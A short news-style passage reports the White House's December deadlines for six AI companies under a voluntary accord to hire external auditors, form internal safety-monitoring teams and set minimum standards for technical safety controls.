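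More companies will soon have to choose an auditor. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies that signed its AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls, and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
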